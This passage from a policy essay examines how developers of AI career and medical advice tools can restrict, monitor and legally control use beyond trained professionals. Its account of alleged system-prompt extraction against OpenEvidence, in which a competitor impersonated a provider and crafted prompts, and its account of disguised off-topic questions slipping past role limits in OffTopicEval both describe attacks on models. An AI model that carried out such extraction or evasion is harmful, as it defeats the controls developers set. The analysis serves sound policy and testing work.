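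Much of the useful information was lost in the conversations between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models' suggested conditions were correct 34.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the conditions participants put in their final answers. In one case, two people described a dangerous brain bleed in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

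A chatbot did improve people's answers to multiple-choice questions in Riedl and Weidmann's experiment, but those questions already contained the information it needed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a ready-made case and a patient's first message the "preformulation gap". Marta's CV is a ready-made case of this kind, but it leaves out the garage invoices. She would probably leave them out of a message to a chatbot too, because she doesn't think of them as work experience.

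Testing a tool on simulated patients doesn't reliably show how it will perform with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing the same roles, the models' results were better than those of the real participants and only weakly related to them. STEPPER, a counselling agent that its developers tested on simulated clients, could therefore do much worse with real ones.

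The models in this trial date from 2024, and later ones are better. But in a more recent stress test, OpenAI's health chatbot, ChatGPT Health, still recommended care that was too slow in 51.6% of emergencies, according to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*. OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect normal use, in which people answer follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026).

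OpenAI has a point about the format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models on similar problems. They averaged 63.6% accuracy on exam-style questions and 70.1% on messages worded as a patient might write them. But the researchers wrote those messages, so the test can't show whether a frightened patient would mention the symptom that matters.

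### Access against errors nobody catches

People who use a career tool alone can catch some of its errors better than a counsellor can. Marta would reject the delivery job at once because she has no licence, and she already knows about her back, the first bus and her son, which a counsellor would have to ask about. But she would have trouble catching errors that match her own mistaken beliefs. If she wrongly thinks she can't use a computer and the recommender leaves out accounts work, she won't notice the omission, and nothing in the list will give her a reason to doubt her belief.

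A chatbot that asks good questions could help clients say what matters to them. In a study with 24 students, *Same Stories, Different Journeys* (Tan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a career chatbot with browsing other people's career stories on social media. The chatbot conversations led students to state limits and preferences they hadn't put into words before. The study didn't test whether this led to better choices.

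For someone with no counsellor, the alternative to the tool is often a web search or no help at all. The evidence that tools do better than these alternatives is mixed. Kai had more influence on students than no contact, and the Danish advice raised earnings when few people had it. The medical chatbots were no better than what people would have used anyway, and were worse for naming the condition.

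Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A student who gets the wrong salary figure from Kai can check it elsewhere before applying. If Marta takes the warehouse job and injures her back, she may be out of work for months, and the developer will probably never learn that the tool's suggestion played a part. A counsellor can make the same mistake, but it affects one client at a time, and she may see that client again. An error in a public tool can affect thousands of people before anyone notices a pattern.

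So it makes sense to offer a tool openly for facts and ideas but require more care for decisions that are hard to reverse. A mental health trial in Israel, which used a different chatbot also called Kai, shows one way to do this. The Washington Times (2026) reports that, among 995 distressed students, those who used the chatbot had better results for depression and anxiety than those in group therapy or on a waiting list. The students had mild to moderate symptoms, and the service could pass them on to a person if their safety was at risk, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*.

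A career tool could similarly let most people explore occupations alone but offer an appointment to anyone who mentions a health problem, has lost several jobs in a row or is about to give up a benefit. Marta would be offered an appointment if the tool asked about her health and she mentioned her back. If she didn't mention it, she would get only the list.

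## What developers can control after release

Suppose the developer of Marta's recommender states that it is for trained counsellors, but an employment service puts it on a tablet in the waiting room. The developer's options depend mostly on where the software runs. The developer can change it or switch it off if it runs on the developer's computers, but may never learn about the waiting-room use if the service has downloaded its own copy.

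### Four forms of release

| Form of release | What the developer can see | What it can restrict | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service for verified professionals | Who holds each account and what they type | Who gets an account and what the tool will answer | The tool, for everyone at once | One account or the whole service |
| Open hosted service | What people type, but usually not whether they are professionals | What the tool will answer and how much each account can use it | The tool, for everyone at once | One account, though its owner may open another, or the whole service |
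| Access for other companies' software | Requests from each company's software, but usually not its screens or its users | Which companies get access and what the model will answer | The model, but not the other company's screens or staffing | One company's access, which cuts off all its clients |
| Downloadable model weights | Downloads, but not use | Only what a licence can forbid | Future versions | The download page, but not the copies people already have |

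The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In the other three forms, the developer runs the model and can log what people type, although privacy law or a contract may stop the developer from reading the logs.

Career tools can combine two of these forms. For example, a small company might offer counsellors a website that sends their questions to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The model supplier sees the text, the website's developer sees who logged in, and only the employment service can see whether a counsellor is in the room.

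OpenAI used to review other companies' applications before they went live. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI began letting developers launch without waiting for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It said it would look for violations by automated and manual methods instead. Under the rules in force since 20 November 2026, a platform that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models needs prior approval, but a company that only uses a model to power its own careers website does not.

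Downloadable weights also have advantages for a careful deployer. An employment service can keep clients' health details on its own computers, and no vendor can suddenly change the tool the way Tessa's vendor did.

### Documentation and disclaimers

A developer can document a model's intended use however the model is released. For a model like the Ghent group's, good documentation would explain that it uses only the CV, that its first suggestion is usually not the job people take next, and that it was tested on past careers rather than with live clients. A manager who reads this might reconsider the tablet, but one who needs to cut costs can ignore it, and the developer won't find out. The documentation is more useful to a client or union that wants to complain, because it shows what the developer said the tool was for.

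The UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, discussed these measures at a workshop on 5 February 2026 with people from industry, clinical practice, academia and patient groups. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the participants' views, which it states are not the regulator's policy. Participants considered two products built on language models, one that writes up consultations for clinicians and one that coaches people on their health. They warned that a name like "Clinical Companion" can make a non-clinical tool look medical. They also suggested that the maker of a product close to the legal boundary could publish an explanation of why it isn't a medical device and how the company keeps it from drifting into medical use.

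Participants thought that simple disclaimers, such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice", were not enough to protect patients. They wanted regulators to look at what a product does. The workshop didn't test how people respond to disclaimers, so this view is informed opinion. It is still plausible, because Marta would see the same five occupations whether or not she read the disclaimer above them.

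Disclaimers may do more for the developer than for users. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes OpenAI's wording on licensed advice as a way to shift liability to users. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* makes a similar point about the same change and notes that people could still ask ChatGPT for legal and medical advice. A company can therefore have good reason to keep a disclaimer even if it doesn't change how people use the tool.

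"Please consult a career counsellor" is also poor advice in a town where the employment service has laid off its counsellors. Marta could at least act on a more specific warning herself, such as "This list does not consider your health".

### Checking who the user is

Some developers try to limit access to professionals. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians is free for physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. To sign up, they need a valid NPI (the number that identifies American health providers) and a licence that an outside company can verify. These checks should keep out most casual users, but they can't prevent a doctor from sharing her login.

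People may also lie to get access to a tool. OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions for clinicians, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), it alleged that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get around its restrictions on non-medical use, then used carefully written prompts to make the AI reveal how it worked. In June, OpenEvidence brought similar suits against two more competitors, Doximity and Veracity Health.

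None of the three suits ended in a ruling on these allegations. OpenEvidence dropped the first after Doximity bought Pathway, intending to pursue the same claims against the new owner (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled with Veracity, which it had accused of breaking its terms of service to gain access (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025), and with Doximity in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). All three defendants were competitors, with commercial secrets at stake. A developer would find it harder to notice a patient who borrows a doctor's login, and would have little reason to sue one.

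A career tool would be harder to restrict in this way because most countries have no register of licensed career counsellors to check against. The developer could accept membership of a professional body or a work email address from an employment service as proof. But relying on the email address lets the employer decide who counts as a counsellor, and in Marta's case the employer put the tablet in the waiting room. Any such check also shuts out people who have no counsellor, such as students at a school that can't afford one.

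### Rules on licensed advice and human review

A developer can also set conditions of use. OpenAI forbids building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The October 2025 wording covered the "provision" of such advice in general, while the current rule is aimed at those who build tools for others. OpenAI also forbids suggesting that the AI itself holds professional credentials, and it requires human review before software automates high-stakes actions in areas including employment, education and essential government services.

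Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the AI's recommendation in 11 high-risk areas, with the authority to change it, before anyone acts on it or it reaches someone who might rely on it. This person must have the training or experience to judge the output, plus a licence where the law requires one. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. In an earlier announcement, *Usage policy update*, Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to output that consumers would see. That wording may have left out an employer's internal software for ranking applicants, which the requirements now clearly cover.

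Applied to Marta, the two sets of rules look roughly like this:

| What the software does | OpenAI's requirement | Anthropic's requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggests occupations | None specific, where careers advice needs no licence | None specific, as careers advice is not one of the 11 areas |
| Diagnoses her back pain | A licensed professional takes part | A qualified person reviews it, and she knows AI was involved |
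| Rejects her job application | Human review | A qualified person reviews it, and she knows AI was involved |
| Stops her benefit | Human review | A qualified person reviews it, and she knows AI was involved |
| Grants her benefit in full | Human review | No review, where the law allows this |

Both companies concentrate on cases where a mistake could do the most damage, which seems reasonable. But a developer that wants a counsellor to see every list of occupations can't rely on the model supplier's rules and has to write that condition into its own terms. The categories can also overlap. If the employment service stops the benefits of clients who don't apply for the suggested jobs, the list becomes part of a benefits decision.

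The model supplier would have trouble detecting a breach. It can search the text it receives for signs of benefit decisions, but staff review the output after it has left the supplier's computers. The requests can be identical whether a counsellor spends ten minutes on each recommendation or a manager approves a hundred at once. Even if the deployer honestly reports that staff can overrule the model, they might seldom do so. Polish caseworkers had the authority to change every profile and very rarely did. A complaint from a client or a member of staff is more likely to expose the problem.

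Anthropic may warn a customer it suspects of a breach, or throttle, suspend or end the customer's access. OpenAI may also cut off access, and it allows appeals. Neither policy includes figures on how often the company has acted because no professional was involved.

### Can a developer enforce its terms?

A developer could take a deployer who breaks its terms to court, but Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American courts would be much help. Copyright would be the strongest basis for a claim because it binds even people who never agreed to the terms, but they think neither a model's weights nor its outputs are likely to qualify for protection. A court could well treat the weights as purely functional, and the companies generally don't claim to own the outputs.

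A contract can exist without copyright, but it binds only those who agreed to it. If a counsellor posts the tool's suggestions online, the contract doesn't bind the people who read them. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley think courts are more likely to enforce rules against harmful uses than rules against building competing models, because there are stronger public reasons to enforce the first kind.

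The federal law against hacking does little to help developers either. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided that people with lawful access to a system don't break that law merely by using it in a forbidden way, so an employment service that pays for the recommender doesn't break it by moving the tool to the waiting room.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, some companies had suspended accounts, but no model creator had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. One possible reason is that these companies trained their models on material from other people's websites, potentially against those sites' terms, so a ruling that upheld terms of use could be used against them. The cost of a lawsuit is an unlikely reason, since some of the companies are among the largest in the world. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to ban.

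A developer that hosts the tool can avoid most of these legal problems by closing the deployer's account. The developer's terms still help because the deployer can read in advance what would lead to closure.

### Licences for downloaded models

Developers who release a model's weights can't cut off a user by closing an account, so they have to depend on the licence. Responsible-AI licences let people use and share a model but forbid certain uses, such as deception or harassment. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal, treated enforcement as an open problem. It noted that many developers are volunteers with little time to pursue violations, and that hosted access could make enforcement easier.

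Many developers have adopted these licences anyway. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted about 40,000 software and model repositories that used them by the end of 2023. Their follow-up, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. It reports that 12.1% had use restrictions. This must mean 12.1% of the licensed models, or nearly 79,000, because the reported shares would otherwise add up to more models than had licences.

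The researchers describe this as growing adoption. The number has probably grown, but they also cite an earlier finding that the share had passed 20% by about the end of 2023. If both percentages were calculated the same way, developers have since been choosing these licences less often relative to others.

Nobody knows how many users obey the licence terms. McDuff and colleagues write that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". Companies already scan software for open-source code, and a similar scan could show that an employment service's website contains a particular model, but not whether clients get the model's output directly or through a counsellor. Researchers are working on hidden marks in a model or its outputs that would reveal where they came from, but these would have the same limitation. McDuff and colleagues also suggest public complaint boards, which would at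 least let someone who has seen the model used without a counsellor report it.

A licence may not stay attached to copies of the model. According to Henderson and Lemley, researchers regularly upload copies of models under different licences, even when they shouldn't. Someone who downloads such a copy may never see the original terms. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the developer also loses its main threat, withdrawing permission to use them.

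STEPPER's base model, Llama 3.1 8B, comes with an acceptable-use policy from Meta. A start-up that turned STEPPER into a counselling app might violate the ethics statement in the STEPPER paper, but that statement expresses intent and isn't a licence condition. To stop the start-up, the developers would need to have included the restriction in the licence, and would then have to discover the app and persuade a court to act.

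### Limits on what the model will answer

A developer can try to make the software refuse certain uses instead of forbidding them. For example, a careers chatbot might have standing instructions to discuss jobs and training but decline questions about medication. Participants in the MHRA workshop suggested such limits, including switching off diagnosis in non-clinical tools and telling users to seek professional advice when they enter something high-risk.

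Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well language models keep to such instructions. They gave each model 21 roles, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. They then asked questions that belonged to the role and exam questions that didn't. They asked the exam questions openly at first and then disguised them to look like part of the role. The score combines two percentages:

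score = 2AR / (A + R)

A is the share of suitable questions the model answers, and R is the share of off-topic questions it refuses, averaged over the open and disguised versions. A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero.

The leading closed models of 2025 scored between about 89 and 97. Many downloadable and smaller models scored far lower, mainly because they failed to refuse disguised off-topic questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24, refusing about a quarter of the openly off-topic questions and fewer than 2% of the disguised ones. STEPPER's further training may have changed this, but it isn't safe to assume that an app built on such a model will stay in its role. Newer models may do better than any of these.

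Developers can improve the results without retraining. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each question to return to the original instructions, one larger Llama model's score rose from 54 to 95. The same reminder lowered a Gemma model's score from 64 to 51 because the model began refusing most of the suitable questions too. A deployer that runs its own copy of a model can delete the instructions.

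A high score on this test would not solve the main problem for a tool meant to support professionals, because the test measures whether a model keeps to its subject, while the developer's condition concerns who is asking. "Which jobs would suit a former order picker?" is on topic whether a counsellor or Marta types it. The developer could have the model ask whether the user is a counsellor, but Marta could falsely click "yes".

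Strict limits can also drive people to other tools. The workshop participants saw that users may lose interest in a medical tool that refuses too much and turn to general chatbots without such limits. They said that unregulated language models should therefore stop giving medical advice. A company that makes a regulated health tool can't impose that on OpenAI or Google, and would benefit commercially if a regulator did. People with no doctor to ask would also lose a source of information, though the evidence that chatbots help them is mixed. Likewise, if the recommender turned Marta away at home, she could ask ChatGPT the same question, while the developer could say that only counsellors use the recommender.

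### Monitoring and withdrawal

A developer who runs the tool can look for patterns that suggest clients are using it without a counsellor. A counsellor's account would normally show many different CVs during office hours. If an account shows one CV twenty times on a Sunday evening, a client has probably borrowed the login.

Even a good detector of client use would wrongly flag many counsellors. Suppose the tool has 10,000 accounts and clients are using 500 of them. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 400 accounts correctly and 475 wrongly. If the developer suspended every flagged account, more than half of those suspended would be counsellors, so it would do better to write to the account holders first.

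The developer would probably not notice the tablet in the waiting room, because it would produce a new CV every few minutes during office hours, as a busy counsellor would. The more careful of Marta's two screens might help, because it has a field for the counsellor's own ideas. If that field is always empty or contains the same word every time, the developer has a reason to ask the employment service how it uses the tool.

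People outside the company may notice unintended uses that don't appear in its logs. The MHRA workshop participants suggested that companies read customer reviews for signs of such use. They thought ordinary users might not recognise when a product was operating outside its purpose, and that clinicians elsewhere in the health system could act as "smoke detectors". They also wanted a way to report unintended use, like the channels for reporting software security flaws. In careers work, an adviser at a charity might notice that three clients have brought in the same printout and have never met a counsellor. This kind of detection becomes less reliable as services employ fewer professionals.

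Once the developer knows about the problem, it has to decide how much to do. It could ask the employment service to remove the tablet, require staff to log in for each session, switch off a feature or end the contract. But the service is a paying customer, and a developer that depends on a few large contracts has a strong reason to accept the service's explanation. A university group has less money at stake but may have no staff left to read the logs once its grant ends.

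Cutting off access can also leave people without help, as it did when NEDA took Tessa down. An employment service that has cut its counsellors could face a similar problem if its recommender stopped working. A contract could reduce the harm by requiring a notice period and a plan for seeing clients without the tool, but the service would need enough counsellors to carry out that plan. If the service runs its own copy, the developer can take down the download page and publish a warning, but the copy will keep working.

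## How the law treats a tool's intended use

When an employment service runs its own copy of a recommender, the developer may be unable to stop it from misusing the tool, but a regulator or a court sometimes can. Their powers often depend on what the developer said the tool was for. This stated purpose can determine whether the software needs a safety review, must meet stricter design rules, or is exempt from both. In some places, saying that a tool supports professionals saves the developer a great deal of work, even though the statement does little to control how people use the tool.

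### Software that a clinician can check

A maker's claim about its tool's intended use has the most value in American medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains.

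The software has to meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline, and it must support or advise a health professional. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the last criterion: the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the developer doesn't intend her to rely primarily on the software.

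A program that suggests three antibiotics and shows the guideline and test results behind each could be exempt from regulation as a medical device. The knee MRI and colonoscopy tools analyse images, so they could not be exempt even if doctors freely overruled them. According to the CITI Program, software for patients and caregivers also generally counts as a device, so the antibiotic program could lose its exemption if its developer sold it to patients.

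The difference makes sense because a doctor can catch mistakes that a patient can't. But the exemption depends on what the software allows the doctor to do, even if she doesn't do it. A developer could meet the criterion by listing sources that doctors on a busy ward don't have time to open.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions the statute didn't contain. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the revised guidance never specifically mentions AI. The paper adds that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual.

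The FDA's 2022 guidance treated tools that give a single answer as devices, because a doctor who sees only one option has less to decide. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. A later FDA could reverse this enforcement choice without going to Congress. For now, the change makes it easier to sell tools like the first of Marta's two screens, which has one recommendation and a button to accept it.

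### Off-label use

American law lets doctors use a legally sold device for a purpose its maker never stated, as long as they are treating their own patient. The maker may not promote that purpose without the FDA's permission. Under a rule the FDA amended in 2021, the agency does not conclude that a maker intends a new use solely because the maker knows doctors use the device that way.

Suppose a company sells a regulated tool for predicting sepsis in adults and learns from its logs that a children's hospital uses it. The company can keep selling the tool for adults, but its sales staff can't recommend it for children. This freedom can help patients, because doctors often have to treat people for whom nobody has tested a product. But it can also leave a developer better off doing nothing about a use it knows is untested.

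The rule protects a doctor's judgement about a patient, but does not similarly protect a manager who puts a tool meant for professionals in a waiting room. Career tools have no regulator-approved label, so using one off-label only means departing from the developer's stated use. Whether that breaks any rule depends on the contract and, in Europe, on the AI Act.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Many of these have an intended purpose listed in Annex III, which covers parts of education, employment and public benefits. The provider, usually the developer, must manage the risks, document and test the system, and design it so that people can oversee it.

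For systems on that list, these duties start on 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in regulated products, such as safety components, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

Tools already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the developer may keep selling the same version. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private careers firm could therefore use an unchanged 2027 recommender indefinitely, while a public employment service could not. Developers update software so often that few tools are likely to stay exempt for long.

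A tool's intended purpose includes the uses its developer describes in instructions, advertisements, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn developers that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. If a brochure shows an admissions officer using the tool to rank applicants, excluding admissions in the small print won't help. The guidelines are a non-binding draft for consultation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

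The Act distinguishes intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the stated purpose that the developer could expect. The developer of a high-risk tool must account for such misuse when managing risks. Foreseeable misuse doesn't normally make a tool high-risk by itself. But if a developer presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended.

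A tool on the EU AI Act's high-risk list stays on it even if a professional is involved. The European Commission reasons that having a human in the process doesn't change what the system is for. Human involvement can matter only for four exemptions, which cover narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for patterns in past decisions, and tasks that prepare for an assessment.

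The Commission interprets "preparing" narrowly. A decision-support tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions can fall under the term, but one that gives a specific recommendation on the case she is handling can't.

None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their work performance or interests. A recommender that uses Marta's CV to predict her next job almost certainly does this. The step that sorts her CV into jobs and dates might be exempt as a separate product, but the Commission would assess it together with the ranking it feeds. To avoid the high-risk duties, a developer therefore has to show that the tool's purpose isn't on the list.

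### One recommender and several users

The same ranking of occupations can fall into either legal category, depending on its intended use. The table applies the Commission's draft to Marta's tool, assuming the developer intends each use.

| Use | High-risk? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private counsellor discusses the list with a client | Probably not | Nobody uses it to hire, admit or refuse anyone |
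| A college admissions office ranks applicants for an accounting course | Yes | It affects who gets a place |
| An employment service uses the list to start a conversation | Unclear | It suggests occupations, while the draft's example concerns vacancies |
| An employment service matches clients to vacancies or training places | Yes | The draft gives both as examples |
| An employment service stops the benefits of clients who ignore the list | Yes | It affects an essential public benefit |

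The draft's closest example to a private counsellor's tool is one that ranks vacancies for a job seeker. The Commission places that tool outside the list because the job seeker starts and manages the search and only she receives the results. A private counsellor isn't the job seeker, but she works on the job seeker's behalf and has no say over who gets the job, so the developer would have a good argument that the same reasoning applies.

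A tool for school counsellors needs more care. Under the draft, a tool that tells educators whether a student should go on to higher education or vocational training is high-risk, even if teachers can override it, but one that only helps students choose courses for themselves is not. The developer's legal position would change if the school wanted to use a list meant for discussion to decide which students may take advanced courses.

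In an admissions office, software that sorts applications by course, without judging the applicants, could be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A chatbot that answers general questions about deadlines doesn't need an exemption, because it isn't on the list of high-risk uses. But scoring applicants by how well their past jobs fit accounting counts as profiling, so a recommender that does this can't qualify for any of the exemptions, even if an admissions officer reads every file.

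The public employment service is a harder case. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that ranks candidates for vacancies or suggests vacancies to job seekers, with caseworkers using the results. Marta's tool suggests occupations rather than vacancies, so its developer could argue that it isn't directly part of recruitment. That argument is reasonable if the counsellor only discusses the list with Marta, but it fails if the counsellor also uses the list to decide which vacancies Marta sees.

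The draft is clearer about training and benefits. It treats matching job seekers to vocational training as high-risk, along with helping a public authority decide who can get unemployment benefit or employment services. Software that rations help, as the Swedish and Polish systems did, would therefore be hard to exclude from the high-risk category, whether or not caseworkers could overrule it.

Under these rules, involving a counsellor can bring a legal burden. A tool made for job seekers is not high-risk when Marta uses it to search for vacancies at home, but a similar tool is high-risk when a caseworker uses it to choose vacancies for her. The Commission's distinction has some merit, because a caseworker can keep a vacancy from Marta, while she can ignore a list she requested herself.

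An employment service that wanted to avoid the duties would have a reason to give clients the tablet and keep staff out of the process. It isn't clear whether that would work, because the service would still own the tablet and choose the software. It would probably fail if the answers went into the client's file or affected her benefits. American medical law creates the opposite incentive, because a doctor's involvement can exempt the software.

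### What a deployer has to do

The developer of a high-risk tool must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when the tool helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies must assess the tool's likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

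The Act sets no minimum length for an appointment, though a regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a tool properly in a five-minute interview like those in Poland. The Act also requires employers to support staff's understanding of AI, but since July 2026 it has stated that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The Act is stricter with a deployer who changes what a tool is for. Suppose the employment service buys a recommender meant only for conversations and starts using it to stop benefits. The new use makes the tool high-risk, which it wasn't before, so the service becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including documenting and testing a model it didn't build.

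The original developer then stops being the provider of that system. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the developer must help the service by handing over technical documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. Regulators can fine a developer that doesn't. But this duty does not apply if the developer clearly specified that nobody should turn the tool into a high-risk system.

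A statement of intended use has a legal effect here, though mostly for the developer. If a service changes the intended use, it takes on duties it probably can't meet alone, which should discourage the change. This deters the service only if it knows the rule and thinks someone might find out.

The rule also has a gap, because it applies only when the change of purpose makes a tool high-risk. If the tool was already high-risk and the service moves it from counsellors' desks to the waiting room, the service breaks its duty to follow the instructions but doesn't automatically take over the developer's duties.

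### When a score is already a decision

The developer's description of a tool matters less under European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Developers of scoring tools could once answer that they only supplied a number and their customers made the decision.

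In a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, the Court of Justice rejected the argument that only the lender makes the decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency about the data it held, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that the lenders made the decisions.

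On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

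The judgment still allows such scores if national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, if a contract makes them necessary, or if the person explicitly consents. In the last two cases, the person has the right to give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 22 might cover a score that determines who gets a training place, but it wouldn't normally cover a list of five occupations used to start a conversation, because the list's effects wouldn't be serious enough.

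The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. An adherence rate alone wouldn't show whether reliance is strong, because staff may often agree with the software without relying on it.

A trial like the Swiss one, in which placement officers accepted nearly all the cantons a computer had drawn at random, would be better evidence. An EU employment service with similar results could hardly claim that its staff made the decisions. Austria's highest administrative court has since applied the SCHUFA reasoning to the national employment service's profiling system.

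How a model is released affects who is legally responsible. If the developer calculates scores on its own computers and sends them to the employment service, the developer is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If the service downloads the model and calculates the scores itself, the duties fall mainly on the service.

### Work that only licensed professionals may do

Some American states allow only licensed people to do certain kinds of work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) has done this for therapy since 1 August 2025. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

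The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* allows therapy professionals to use AI for scheduling, billing, client records and similar tasks, as long as they take full responsibility for it. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically. AI may generate a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. If AI assists with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count.

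STEPPER is a counselling agent that its developers call a decision-support tool, but it writes the words the client reads. A therapist in Illinois therefore couldn't let it talk to clients, even if she supervised every session. The Act applies to what the software does, however its developers describe it.

A tool that suggests replies for a therapist to send, as CARE does for volunteers, is harder to classify. The therapist decides what to send, so the software never addresses the client. But the Act permits support tasks only if they "do not involve therapeutic communication", and drafting a comforting reply arguably does. Yet the Act also allows AI to draft treatment plans that a therapist approves, which suggests legislators accepted some help with the substance of therapy.

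The Act has broad exceptions. It doesn't apply to peer support, religious counselling, or self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Tessa's body-image course might have qualified as self-help, and the volunteers it was supposed to replace weren't necessarily licensed either, so the Act might not have prevented what happened at NEDA. A product's label still matters, because a company can try to qualify for the self-help exception by dropping the word "therapy".

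The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act doesn't define how to count violations. If an app held 1,000 unlawful conversations, the maximum penalty could be $10,000 or $10 million, depending on whether the department counted the app as one violation or each conversation as a separate one.

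Some companies reacted quickly. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the therapy app Ash had blocked users in Illinois. People there could still use ChatGPT, but the law also protects them from apps falsely presented as therapists.

Other states have set different limits. A 2025 Nevada law stops public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of school counsellors, but it doesn't reserve careers advice for them. Since January 2026, California has regulated what AI products claim rather than the work they do, by prohibiting them from implying that they hold a healthcare licence.

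None of this would protect the job of Marta's counsellor, because helping someone choose an occupation isn't therapy, and careers advice usually needs no licence. Legislators could require one, which would keep out unqualified advisers and chatbots but leave people without advice where licensed counsellors were scarce. The requirement would be hard to justify without evidence that counsellors get better results than the tools.

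### Who answers for harm

Fines under these laws go to the state and don't compensate the person harmed. Suppose Marta takes the warehouse job shown on the tablet in the waiting room and injures her back. She could try to hold the employment service, the developer or any counsellor involved responsible.

The counsellor's liability is the easiest to judge. If she knew about the lifting restriction from Marta and recommended the job anyway, she was probably careless, and her employer would usually be liable. The tool's recommendation would be a weak defence, particularly if its instructions were to ask about health. Keeping a professional in the process can therefore shift the blame from the developer to the person with the least control over the software and the length of the appointment.

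In the tablet case, no counsellor made a mistake, so Marta would have to show that the service was careless in giving clients a tool meant for trained staff. She could use the developer's documentation to show that the service had ignored the tool's stated use. The service could reply that Marta knew about her back better than anyone.

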